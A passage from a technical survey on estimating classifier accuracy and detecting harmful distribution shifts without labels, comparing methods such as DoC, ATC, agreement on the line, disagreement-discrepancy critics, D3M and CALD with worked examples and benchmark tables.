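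These correlations measure how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Suppose that, between a weak and a strong model, accuracy falls from 80% to 78% on 77% of the images and rises from 40% to 70% on the rest. The correlation on the large subset could be close to −1, even though the strong model is only 2 points less accurate on those patients and about 5 points more accurate overall. The threshold is also lenient, because a correlation of magnitude 0.3 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.09, whereas most of Miller and colleagues' lines have an $R^2$ above 0.9.

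Mislabelled test images could create some of the reversal. In a task with two classes, a better model more often gives the true answer for such an image, which counts as a mistake. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the images that most models got wrong showed only a weak correlation. That check is not decisive, since when all models score near zero on a set of images, there is little variation to correlate. In the preprint's abstract, they write that the positive line is "often" due to pooling, but in the conference abstract they write only that it "can be" an artefact of pooling.

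### Whether the exceptions are rare

Defenders of the line can reply that it appears on most natural benchmarks and that the exceptions come from unusual models, added label noise or a deliberate search for bad subsets. Miller and colleagues never claimed that every shift has a line. But on the rebuilt test sets and the satellite images, they knew of no model trained only on the reference data that departed substantially from the lines, except models mixed with random guessing.

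The benchmarks are too narrow to give much support to the claim that exceptions are rare. Six of the ten shifts in Miller and colleagues' main results start from CIFAR-10, and most of the closest fits come from test sets that other people assembled with the same classes. Of the three shifts from practical applications in their experiments, the satellite images showed a tight linear trend, the wildlife camera images showed a looser one that depended on pretraining, and the tumour patches showed none. TableShift's correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy adds little evidence, because it pools tasks that differ in difficulty.

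Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited the leading benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that most show the line. This supports the defenders' count, but the researchers' explanation is that these benchmarks contain no shift that would make a spurious feature harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the line is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses such features. The researchers do not show that harmful shifts are common in deployment, and a team whose new data resemble the benchmarks can still rank its models by in-distribution accuracy.

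Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with positive lines for small shifts, inverse lines for larger ones and no successful models for extreme ones. If so, a team could at least use a distance to judge when to stop trusting the line. But they call this ordering informal and measured no distances to support it. In Miller and colleagues' results, replacing every CIFAR-10 photograph with one from another collection left a nearly perfect line, while adding random noise to the original photographs did not.

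Nobody has estimated how often the line fails in deployment, and Teney and colleagues say this would be difficult. For a team choosing between two models, a small labelled sample may be enough to show which is more accurate. With 50 independent cases from the new hospital, the margin of error for a tumour detector that is right half the time is about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from one that is right 95% of the time.

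## Estimating error from the model's own outputs

A team that cannot get even 50 labels still has the model's predictions on the new data. Unlike a distance between inputs, these predictions contain information about $e(x)$, the chance that the model is wrong on input $x$. A classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted label, estimates $1-e(x)$.

### Difference of confidences

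If the confidence were right for every input, its average over the deployment data would equal the model's accuracy there, however far the inputs had moved. In practice, neural networks are often overconfident. Guillory and colleagues therefore start from the known accuracy on reference data and subtract the drop in average confidence, $\bar c$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{dep}}=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}}-\big(\bar c_{\text{ref}}-\bar c_{\text{dep}}\big)$$

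The drop is called the difference of confidences (DoC). Overconfidence cancels out if it is equally large on both datasets, and the method relies on this assumption instead of labels.

Suppose the lender's model has 98% confidence for applicants with long (A) or short (B) credit histories, and 70% for those with none (C). It is wrong about 60% of group C, so it is badly overconfident there.

| Case | Total variation distance | Average confidence | Error estimated by DoC | Actual error |
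|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 0 | 96.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Applicants shift from A to B | 0.50 | 96.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Applicants shift from A to C | 0.10 | 93.8% | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| Labels in A reverse | 0 | 96.6% | 4.9% | 62.5% |

Unlike the distance, DoC ranks the first two shifts correctly. But it underestimates the harm of the shift to C by 3 points, because the model is most overconfident about the applicants that shift brings in. When the labels reverse, the model's outputs stay the same, and so does every estimate based on them.

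A newer version of DoC, described in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), corrects each predicted class separately. In the lender's case, the model might be 2 points too confident when it predicts repayment and 20 points too confident when it predicts default. If it predicts default for 10% of reference applicants, its average overconfidence is 3.8 points, but if it predicts default for 40% of the new ones, the average is 9.2 points. The newer version would correct by 9.2 points, while the original DoC would still correct by 3.8.

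### A threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues estimate error by counting uncertain predictions instead of averaging confidences. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a threshold so that the share of reference predictions below it equals the model's error on the reference data. The estimated deployment error is the share of deployment predictions below that threshold.

| Data | Confidence of ten predictions (%) |
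|---|---|
| Reference | 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 65, 55 |
| Deployment | 98, 95, 91, 88, 82, 74, 66, 62, 58, 52 |

Suppose the model is right about eight of the ten reference cases. ATC then sets its threshold at 68%, which leaves two reference predictions below it. Four of the ten deployment predictions fall below 68%, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. The average confidence drops by 6.2 points, from 82.8% to 76.6%, so DoC subtracts 6.2 points from the reference accuracy of 80% and estimates 73.8%. Finding out which estimate is closer would require labels for the deployment cases.

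ATC assumes only that the number of predictions below the threshold matches the number of mistakes on the new data, as it does on the reference data. The two reference mistakes don't have to be the two least confident predictions. The threshold would be the same if the model had been wrong at 95% and at 55%.

Garg and colleagues compared several methods after calibrating each model's confidence on reference data. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. The method in the third column estimates error as the rate at which two separately trained copies of a model disagree. ATC here applies its threshold to the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

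| Shift | DoC | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Living-17 groups ImageNet's living things into 17 broad classes. In the last row, the test images belong to the same classes but show kinds of animal absent from the training data. ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but an average error of 11 points is too large for most decisions about whether to keep using a model.

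### Direct comparisons with distance

Guillory and colleagues made the fullest comparison of confidence with distance, using regressions fitted on corrupted ImageNet images. The table gives the average absolute error over twelve models, in percentage points, on corruptions not used in the fitting, on natural shifts and on ImageNet-A.

| Predictor | Other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
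|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence, no regression | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| DoC, no regression | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| AUC of a classifier that separates the datasets | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |

The distances did about as well as DoC on other corruptions, but their errors were at least twice as large as DoC's on natural shifts. All the predictors failed on ImageNet-A.

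Much of the distances' prediction error on natural shifts comes from converting them to accuracy. Across those shifts, the separating classifier's AUC correlated more strongly with the actual accuracy losses than the Fréchet distance or MMD did, but its predictions were much worse because the line fitted on corruptions had the wrong slope for sketches and video frames. DoC is already in units of accuracy, so it can work without a regression. Its advantage also depends on the data used to fit the regressions. When Guillory and colleagues fitted them on natural shifts and tested them on two groups of corruptions, the Fréchet distance had errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for DoC.

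Even among corruptions, shifts of nearly equal distance can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested a network on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Two of these had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04, but the network's accuracy was 61.1% on the first and 47.0% on the second. Any smooth conversion from distance to accuracy would be off by about 7 points or more for at least one of them. A pair with nearly equal MMD had accuracies of 66.5% and 47.7%. Guillory and colleagues' averages show that the errors are usually smaller than in these pairs.

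### Confident errors

Garg and colleagues analyse a simple case in which ATC is exact, and the same case shows how it fails. Each input has one feature that fully determines the label and a spurious feature that usually agrees with the label. The model is a linear classifier that uses both.

As an invented example, suppose the strength of the true feature is spread evenly between 1 and 11. When the spurious feature indicates the correct label, the model is always right and confident. When it indicates the wrong label, the model is wrong below a strength of 5, which covers 40% of these inputs, and its confidence grows with the distance from 5. ATC then sets a threshold that marks strengths from 3 to 7 as uncertain, which is also 40% of these inputs.

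| Situation | Share with a misleading spurious feature | Actual error | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Spurious feature misleads more often | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, and strengths stop at 5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the reference data, the model makes high-confidence errors between 1 and 3 and low-confidence correct predictions between 5 and 7. ATC misses the first group and wrongly counts the second as errors, but the groups are the same size, so its total is still right. The last shift removes the low-confidence correct predictions, and ATC then estimates only half the actual number of errors. The label still depends on the features as before, so ATC can fail even under covariate shift.

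New kinds of animal probably cause the same problem on Living-17, since a network can be confident in its answer about a species it has never seen. The confidences do not reveal this problem. A team might suspect one if ATC and DoC gave very different estimates, as in the ten-point example, but close estimates would not rule one out because both methods can miss the same confident errors.

### How the predictions spread over classes

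A failing model may put most inputs into a few classes, which average confidence does not reveal. Xie and colleagues measure how far apart the predicted classes are in the model's embeddings. They group the deployment images by predicted class, compute each group's mean embedding, and take the logarithm of the weighted squared distances from these means to the overall mean. Their score explained 97.2% of the variation in accuracy over corruptions of CIFAR-10. It needs no reference data, but converting it to an accuracy estimate still requires a regression on labelled data from shifted distributions.

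*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve label-free signals, none of which is a distance between inputs. The nuclear norm performed best overall. It is the sum of the singular values of the matrix that lists the model's predicted probabilities for every input. Its normalised values are easy to work out for a large sample and two classes.

| Predictions | Nuclear norm |
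|---|---|
| Certain, half in each class | 1.00 |
| Certain, 95% in one class | 0.85 |
| Certain, all in one class | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class on every input | 0.50 |

The nuclear norm therefore falls both when the model becomes unsure and when its predictions concentrate in one class. In four image settings, mostly with artificial corruptions, it explained 98.4% of the variation in a model's accuracy on average, compared with 89.1% for ATC and 86.5% for DoC. Confidence-based methods did badly on some networks. For ConvNeXt, ATC explained only 41% of the variation on corrupted ImageNet images, while the nuclear norm explained 97%.

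The gap was wider when Deng and colleagues ranked 45 tumour detectors by their accuracy at a new hospital in Camelyon17, where in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide. The rank correlation was 0.77 for the nuclear norm, 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC. But on a rebuilt ImageNet test set, ATC reached 0.99 and the nuclear norm 0.94.

This signal assumes that the true classes are roughly equally common. If 5% of the lender's applicants default, a perfect and fully certain model scores only 0.85, and a rise in defaults could increase the score while the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm, but not DoC, became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. When a model's predictions become more lopsided, a team cannot tell from them alone whether the model has failed or one class has become more common.

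### Agreement on the line

The methods so far examine one model at a time, but Baek and colleagues use a collection of neural networks to estimate the slope and intercept that accuracy on the line leaves unknown. They found that when networks' accuracies on old and new data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. They call this agreement on the line. Measuring agreement requires only the networks' predictions.

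Suppose a team has three networks. It computes how often each pair agrees on the reference data and on the deployment data, then converts these rates to the probit scale.

| Pair | Agreement on reference data | Agreement on deployment data | Probit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 93.3% | 81.6% | 1.50 and 0.90 |
| 1 and 3 | 90.3% | 77.0% | 1.30 and 0.74 |
| 2 and 3 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 1.00 and 0.50 |

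The three points lie on a line with slope 0.8 and intercept −0.3. With real data, the team would use least squares:

$$\hat a,\hat b=\arg\min_{a,b}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}^{\text{dep}}_{ij})-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}^{\text{ref}}_{ij})-b\Big)^2$$

If network 1 has an accuracy of 95.5% on the reference data, or 1.7 on the probit scale, its predicted value on the deployment data is $0.8\times1.7-0.3=1.06$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 85.5%.

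A refined version also uses how often each pair of networks agrees on the deployment data. On the probit scale, it subtracts the pair's agreement on the reference data from their average accuracy on that data, multiplies the difference by $\hat a$, and adds the pair's agreement on the deployment data to predict their average accuracy there. Three networks give three such equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies.

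The next table gives the refined version's average error in percentage points. The second column shows the fit of the agreement line, which a team can check without labels.

| Deployment data | $R^2$ of agreement line | Agreement on the line | ATC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt test set) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another rebuilt set) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
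| ImageNetV2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 |

On the last two datasets, the models' accuracies do not fall close to a line, and one can tell this from the scattered agreement rates before anyone labels an image. No confidence method has such a check. Baek and colleagues report that their method beats the others on both datasets, but by their own numbers plain average confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photographs, with an error of 4.5 points.

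A team with only one network can save copies of it during training and compare their predictions. Estimates made this way were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that the linear trends in accuracy and agreement both become stronger when the models adapt to the new inputs, so the method may work on more shifts.

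A tight agreement line is weaker evidence than a scattered one, because it can have the wrong slope. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fits almost perfectly, but its slope is 0.84, while the accuracy line's is 0.77. Agreement may also fall on a line for random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods, but with a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues could not explain why the two lines match for neural networks.

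### Models that share their mistakes

Agreement can predict accuracy only if the models' mistakes differ enough. Foundation models, large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then fine-tune briefly for a task, may not meet this condition. Copies fine-tuned from the same base may make the same errors on new data, so their agreement can stay high while their accuracy falls.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: giving the last layer different random starting values, shuffling the training data differently, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score.

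| Source of differences | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's starting values | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only varying the starting values reliably produced matching lines. With the other two, agreement on the image datasets still fell on a tight line, but the line was close to the diagonal, so the copies agreed almost as often on the new data as on the old. A team that checked only the fit would have accepted the line and predicted almost no drop in accuracy. The team can avoid this mistake by controlling how it makes the copies, but it cannot detect the mistake from the unlabelled data.

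Variety can also come from using copies of different base models. On language tasks, models pretrained on different collections of text fell on common lines for both accuracy and agreement. Mixing base models may not work for images, where pretraining on different collections can put models on different accuracy lines.

Using varied models doesn't help if they all learned the same rule and that rule has stopped working. When a failed join in the streaming service's data fills in zeros for active listeners, every model trained on the old data is likely to make the same mistake and predict that those listeners will leave.

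### A critic that disagrees as much as possible

A more cautious approach asks how wrong the model could be if the true labels followed some other plausible rule. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic $c$, to agree with the model $f$ on reference inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

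$$D(f,c)=P_{\text{dep}}\big[f(x)\ne c(x)\big]-P_{\text{ref}}\big[f(x)\ne c(x)\big]$$

If the true labelling rule $y^*$ took the critic's place, $D(f,y^*)$ would be exactly the error gap. Nobody knows $y^*$ on the deployment data, but nature did not choose it to embarrass this particular model. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that a critic trained for that purpose reaches a discrepancy at least as large. With $n$ reference and $m$ deployment points, it follows with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

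$$R_{\text{dep}}(f)\le \hat R_{\text{ref}}(f)+\hat D(f,c)+\sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\log(1/\delta)}{2nm}}$$

The square root adds 3.4 percentage points when both samples have 10,000 points and $\delta=0.01$.

If the critic can relabel each of the lender's groups, the largest discrepancy equals the total variation distance. Ignoring the sampling term, the bound is then the reference error plus that distance. This bound again ranks the lender's three shifts in the wrong order, and it is far below the actual error when the labels in A reverse.

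The bound becomes more useful when the critics are simpler. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics on the network's embeddings or on its logits, the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. In their bound, one classifier in each pair is always the deployed model, which leaves much less freedom than the older distance of Ben-David and colleagues. That distance lets both classifiers vary, and together they can often mark out a region that contains most of the new data and little of the old.

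Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. It is useful because people can judge whether it is plausible. If every simple rule that fits the old labels implies low error on the new data, the error could be high only if the true labels followed a complicated rule.

### Two revisions of the critic

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that the critic is trained toward conflicting goals on inputs that are common in both datasets. They train another classifier to tell the datasets apart and use it to reduce the critic's reward for disagreeing on deployment inputs that resemble reference inputs. Their comparison covers many image datasets and one dataset of online comments. In the table below, the middle columns cover models with ordinary training or certain forms of adaptation, and the last column covers models whose training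 made old and new embeddings hard to tell apart. A prediction is safe if the true accuracy is at least as high as predicted.

| Method | Average error (points) | Safe predictions | Safe predictions, matched embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 3% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 16% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 20% |
| Original critic, on logits | 15.3 | 99% | 75% |
| Revised critic, on logits | 11.9 | 93% | 73% |

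An unbiased estimator would be safe about half the time, so the confidence methods systematically underestimate error. The critics are less accurate on average but far safer. The revision is more accurate than the original but fails about 7% of the time, compared with 1% for the original. The formula allowed a failure rate of 1%.

Both critics are much less safe to rely on when training has matched the embeddings from the two distributions. Such training can discard the differences that a critic needs, as in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample. A team can anticipate this failure because it knows how it trained its model.

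The revision assumes that the model's mistakes on inputs common to both datasets make up no larger a share of the deployment data than of the reference data. The assumption fails if familiar but difficult inputs become more frequent, as when the lender receives more applicants from group C. In an idealised version with two labels and an exact separating classifier, the revised critic gains by disagreeing on a group only if the group's share has grown by more than about 62%, so a difficult group could grow by half without raising the bound.

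Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how both versions train the critic. Disagreement is either 0 or 1 for each input, so it has no useful gradient, and training replaces it with a smooth loss. With more than two classes, a critic that minimises this loss exactly may still not maximise the discrepancy. The critic should disagree on inputs that are more common in the deployment data than in the reference data. With ten classes, the original loss instead makes it agree on any input whose reference frequency is more than about 56% of its deployment frequency.

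If one kind of image makes up 6% of the old data and 8% of the new, the critic would add 2 points to the discrepancy by disagreeing with the model on those images. It agrees instead, so the bound is 2 points too low. The loss does not have this flaw when there are two classes, as in the lender's task.

Marchant and colleagues propose a replacement loss and prove that it finds the largest discrepancy given unlimited data and unrestricted critics. Of the losses compared, it reached the highest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. A better-trained critic raises the bound, whereas discounting familiar inputs lowers it.

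We can tell without labels that a critic was poorly trained if another critic has a clearly larger discrepancy on the same data. But unlabelled data cannot show whether the true labels differ from the model's predictions more than any available critic does. Even with the new loss, the bounds failed more often than the formula allows when $\delta$ was small.

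## Trials of whether alarms separate harmful from benign shifts

To test a monitor, researchers collect shifts for which they have labeled data from both before and after the shift. They measure how much the model's error rises under each shift, and classify the shift as harmful if the rise exceeds a chosen tolerance and benign otherwise. They then run the monitor without the deployment labels and count how often it raises an alarm on the harmful shifts and how often it raises none on the benign ones.

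Both counts matter, as the lender's two covariate shifts show. A monitor with a total variation distance cut-off of 0.3 flags the benign shift from A to B and misses the harmful one from A to C. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 catches the harmful shift, but only because the monitor then raises an alarm on everything.

Many monitors have a stated false-alarm rate, often 5%, that applies only to batches of unchanged data. A monitor can meet that rate and still raise an alarm on every batch from a benign shift, because those batches do differ from the reference data.

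### Testing for a rise in risk

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that the data have not changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas replaced this with the hypothesis that the model's average error since deployment exceeds its reference error by no more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Their test needs deployment labels. It computes an upper confidence bound $U$ on the reference error, updates a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the average deployment error as each label arrives, and raises an alarm as soon as

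$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so with a chosen probability they all hold at once, however often someone checks them. Ordinary tests lack this property, so a lender that ran an independent test at the 5% significance level every month would raise at least one false alarm in 46% of the years when nothing changed.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) restates the guarantee that if the average error never exceeds the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the error rates chosen for the two bounds. This holds for any type of shift, as long as the cases are independent.

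Suppose the lender's upper bound is 5.5% and its tolerance is 2 points, so the alarm goes off only if the lower bound exceeds 7.5%. If the error has been 10.7% since deployment and the lower bound is about three standard errors below the observed average, the test needs roughly 840 loan outcomes. It would also detect the reversal of labels in group A within a few dozen outcomes. But the lender learns the outcomes a year or more after the applications.

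### Detectron and its false alarms

Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) needs no labels from deployment. Like Rosenfeld and Garg's method, it trains new classifiers to match the original model's performance on the training data but disagree with its predictions on the new batch. It raises an alarm if these classifiers disagree with the model more often than similar classifiers do on fresh reference data.

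Amoukou and colleagues describe how Detectron can raise a false alarm. Suppose a model classifies every input correctly, even after the inputs move to a region with no training data. Another classifier can fit the training data just as well but draw its boundary differently in the new region, which leads Detectron to raise an alarm.

### Estimated errors in place of labels

Amoukou and colleagues keep the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas but, in place of the missing labels, use a second model to estimate the first model's error from the inputs. These estimates are usually poor, and in the main experiments on tabular data they explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. The method therefore uses them only to flag cases that probably have a high error.

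An engineer first uses labelled reference data to choose two thresholds, one above which an error counts as high and one above which an estimated error leads the method to flag the case. At most a fifth of the flagged reference cases may have a low error. Among the pairs of thresholds that meet this limit, the engineer picks the one that flags the largest share of the high errors. After deployment, the method tracks the share of new cases it flags and subtracts the share of reference cases it flagged wrongly. Apart from margins for sampling error, the result is a lower bound on how common high errors have become.

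Suppose 12% of reference cases have a high error. The method flags 10% of the reference cases, of which 8.5 percentage points have a high error and 1.5 have a low one. If it later flags 13% of new cases, its lower bound on the share with a high error is 13% minus 1.5%, or 11.5%. This is below 12%, so comparing it with the share of all reference cases that had a high error raises no alarm, even if the true share has risen to 14%. The researchers therefore also propose comparing 11.5% with the 8.5% of reference cases that were flagged and had a high error. This version detects much more, but its guarantee covers only the high errors that the method flags, which can become more common without any rise in high errors overall.

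The guarantee also assumes that the share of wrongly flagged cases is no higher in the deployment data than in the reference data. In the researchers' experiments, this held only about half the time, though when it failed, the difference was often below 1 percentage point.

In one trial, researchers created thousands of shifts in four tabular datasets by removing most of one subgroup from the training data and gradually bringing it back after deployment. The test raised alarms based on estimated errors, and they counted a shift as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm given the true errors. The more sensitive version of the test caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that averages the estimated errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

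The method did worse on natural shifts. The researchers trained an income model on each American state's 2014 census data and tested it on other states and years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, while the averaging method caught only 1%. Of the method's alarms, 1.9% were false. The researchers counted any rise in error as harm, so harmful shifts were probably common, which helps keep the share of false alarms low.

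In a comparison on health survey data, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts in the largest batches, but 60% of its alarms were false. The method of Amoukou and colleagues caught 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. However, before any shift had begun, Detectron raised an alarm in 66% of runs with 100 cases and 88% of runs with 1,000. A correctly calibrated test should rarely do this, so the comparison probably understates how well Detectron can work.

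### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, a monitor that doesn't require training new classifiers for every batch. They build the deployed network with a last layer that gives a probability distribution over class scores instead of one fixed set. For a batch of inputs, D3M draws many sets of scores, draws a random label for each input from the resulting probabilities, and records how often the labels differ from the model's predictions. It keeps the highest disagreement rate among the draws. The engineer repeats this on many held-out reference batches, and D3M raises an alarm when a new batch's rate exceeds a chosen percentile of the reference rates, such as the 90th.

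D3M's false-alarm rate on unchanged data is set at about 10%. Under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, D3M provably detects harmful shifts given enough data and raises no alarm for benign ones.

D3M is close to a test for a drop in average confidence. If the model gives its predicted label a probability of 90%, a label drawn from the same probabilities differs from the prediction 10% of the time. D3M differs from a plain confidence test only in adjusting the probabilities and taking the highest disagreement rate, so it probably misses confident errors too.

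It was tested on three shifts known to be harmful. The table gives the share of runs with an alarm on batches of 50 cases.

| Monitor | Heart disease, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier that separates the samples | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, whose images look much like the original CIFAR-10 images, the two distance-based tests detected the shift less than 10% of the time, which is below the false-alarm rate allowed on unchanged data. Detectron and D3M did much better, though D3M's results on the heart disease data varied widely between runs.

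All three shifts in this table are harmful, so it provides no evidence on whether the monitors stay silent when a shift is benign. That evidence comes from a trial on hospital records, in which a model predicted death within 14 days. When the model was trained on patients from before 2018 and applied to later ones, its performance barely changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other monitors. When it was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and older patients were added, its performance fell, and all the monitors detected the shift. This is the right kind of trial because it includes both harmful and benign shifts, but it has only one benign shift.

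### Fourteen shifts and two tabular models

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues ran a fuller trial with seven benign and seven harmful shifts. They compared their monitor, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), with 15 other signals, including distances, confidence measures and two-sample tests. The predictions came from two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL. For images and text, these networks received embeddings from other networks as inputs.

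CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network toward two goals. One is to classify 128 labelled reference cases, called anchors, correctly. The other is to abandon the network's own predictions on a batch of 128 new cases. After 50 steps, CALD records the loss on the anchors. One step of size $\eta$ changes that loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{anchor}}\approx-\eta\big(\lVert g_a\rVert^2+g_a\cdot g_b\big)$$

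where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients for the anchor goal and the batch goal. If the new cases resemble the anchors, the goals conflict, because a change that spoils predictions on the batch also spoils them on the anchors. The product $g_a\cdot g_b$ is then negative and the anchor loss stays high. If the network represents the new cases very differently, the goals interfere less and the loss falls further. The engineer runs the procedure on 50 reference batches, and CALD raises an alarm when a new batch's anchor loss is in the lowest 5% of the reference values.

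With 50 reference batches and settings fixed in advance, the false-alarm rate on unchanged inputs is at most $0.05+1/51$, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover benign shifts. A theorem shows that the expected anchor loss falls when the shift is extreme enough, but its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

The next table shows the share of batches on which each monitor raised an alarm. A good monitor would have low shares in the first seven rows and high shares in the last seven.

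| Task | Reference and deployment data | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Men; women | +9.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes (readmission) | Emergency; elective patients | +2.3 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon (star ratings) | Different reviewers | −1.5 | 34% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit (default) | University; graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
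| Folktables (income) | Two American states | −3.1 | 100% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank (telemarketing) | Before; after the crash of September 2008 | −4.4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Pairing of hair colour and sex reversed | −4.5 | 46% | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | No mention; mention of demographic groups | −7.4 | 91% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | Different hospitals | −8.9 | 100% | 19% | 100% |
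| Waterbirds (bird type) | Usual; unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (objects) | Rebuilt test set | −12.4 | 68% | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland; Hungary | −15.6 | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| PACS (objects) | Photographs; artworks and sketches | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype (forest type) | Lower; higher elevation | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The MMD monitor flagged 68% to 100% of batches on the harmful shifts, but it also flagged every batch on five of the seven benign shifts, including Adult, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. A trial without benign shifts would have missed these false alarms.

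CALD did better on benign shifts but still often raised false alarms on Bank and Diabetes with both networks, on Credit and CelebA mainly with TabPFN, and on Folktables with TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these to the anchor loss, which responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, not just in the mistake region. They describe CALD as the only monitor that usually gets both harmful and benign shifts right. For benign shifts, this claim partly relies on taking the better of the two networks for each dataset, and a lender could not tell which network was better without labels.

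### How the scoring affects the result

The line between benign and harmful in this trial is a loss of 4.8 points, which is a limit on sampling noise and not a judgement about what users can tolerate. With $N=1{,}280$ cases from each side, it equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{N}}=0.048$$

With ten times as many cases, it would be 1.5 points. Under the lender's tolerance of 2 points, Credit, Folktables, Bank and CelebA would all count as harmful. The alarms on Bank would then be correct, but CALD would have missed a harmful shift on Folktables with TabPFN. The alarms on Adult and Diabetes would remain false at any tolerance, since accuracy rose on both. The researchers measured the losses only for TabPFN and applied the same classification to TabICL.

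CALD raised no alarm on Adult, although its anchor losses separated men from women perfectly. The losses were higher for women, and CALD raises an alarm only when they fall. The other signals may not have had this advantage, because the researchers set the direction of each signal so that its AUC was at least 0.5, which can turn a rise in confidence into an alarm. In the main results, a monitor based on average confidence raised an alarm on every Adult batch, but a version in an appendix that responds only to drops in confidence raised none.

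In that appendix, Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether adding the confidence drop would reduce false alarms, running CALD on TabPFN with one fixed learning rate. The table gives averages over the shifts, including two versions of Camelyon17.

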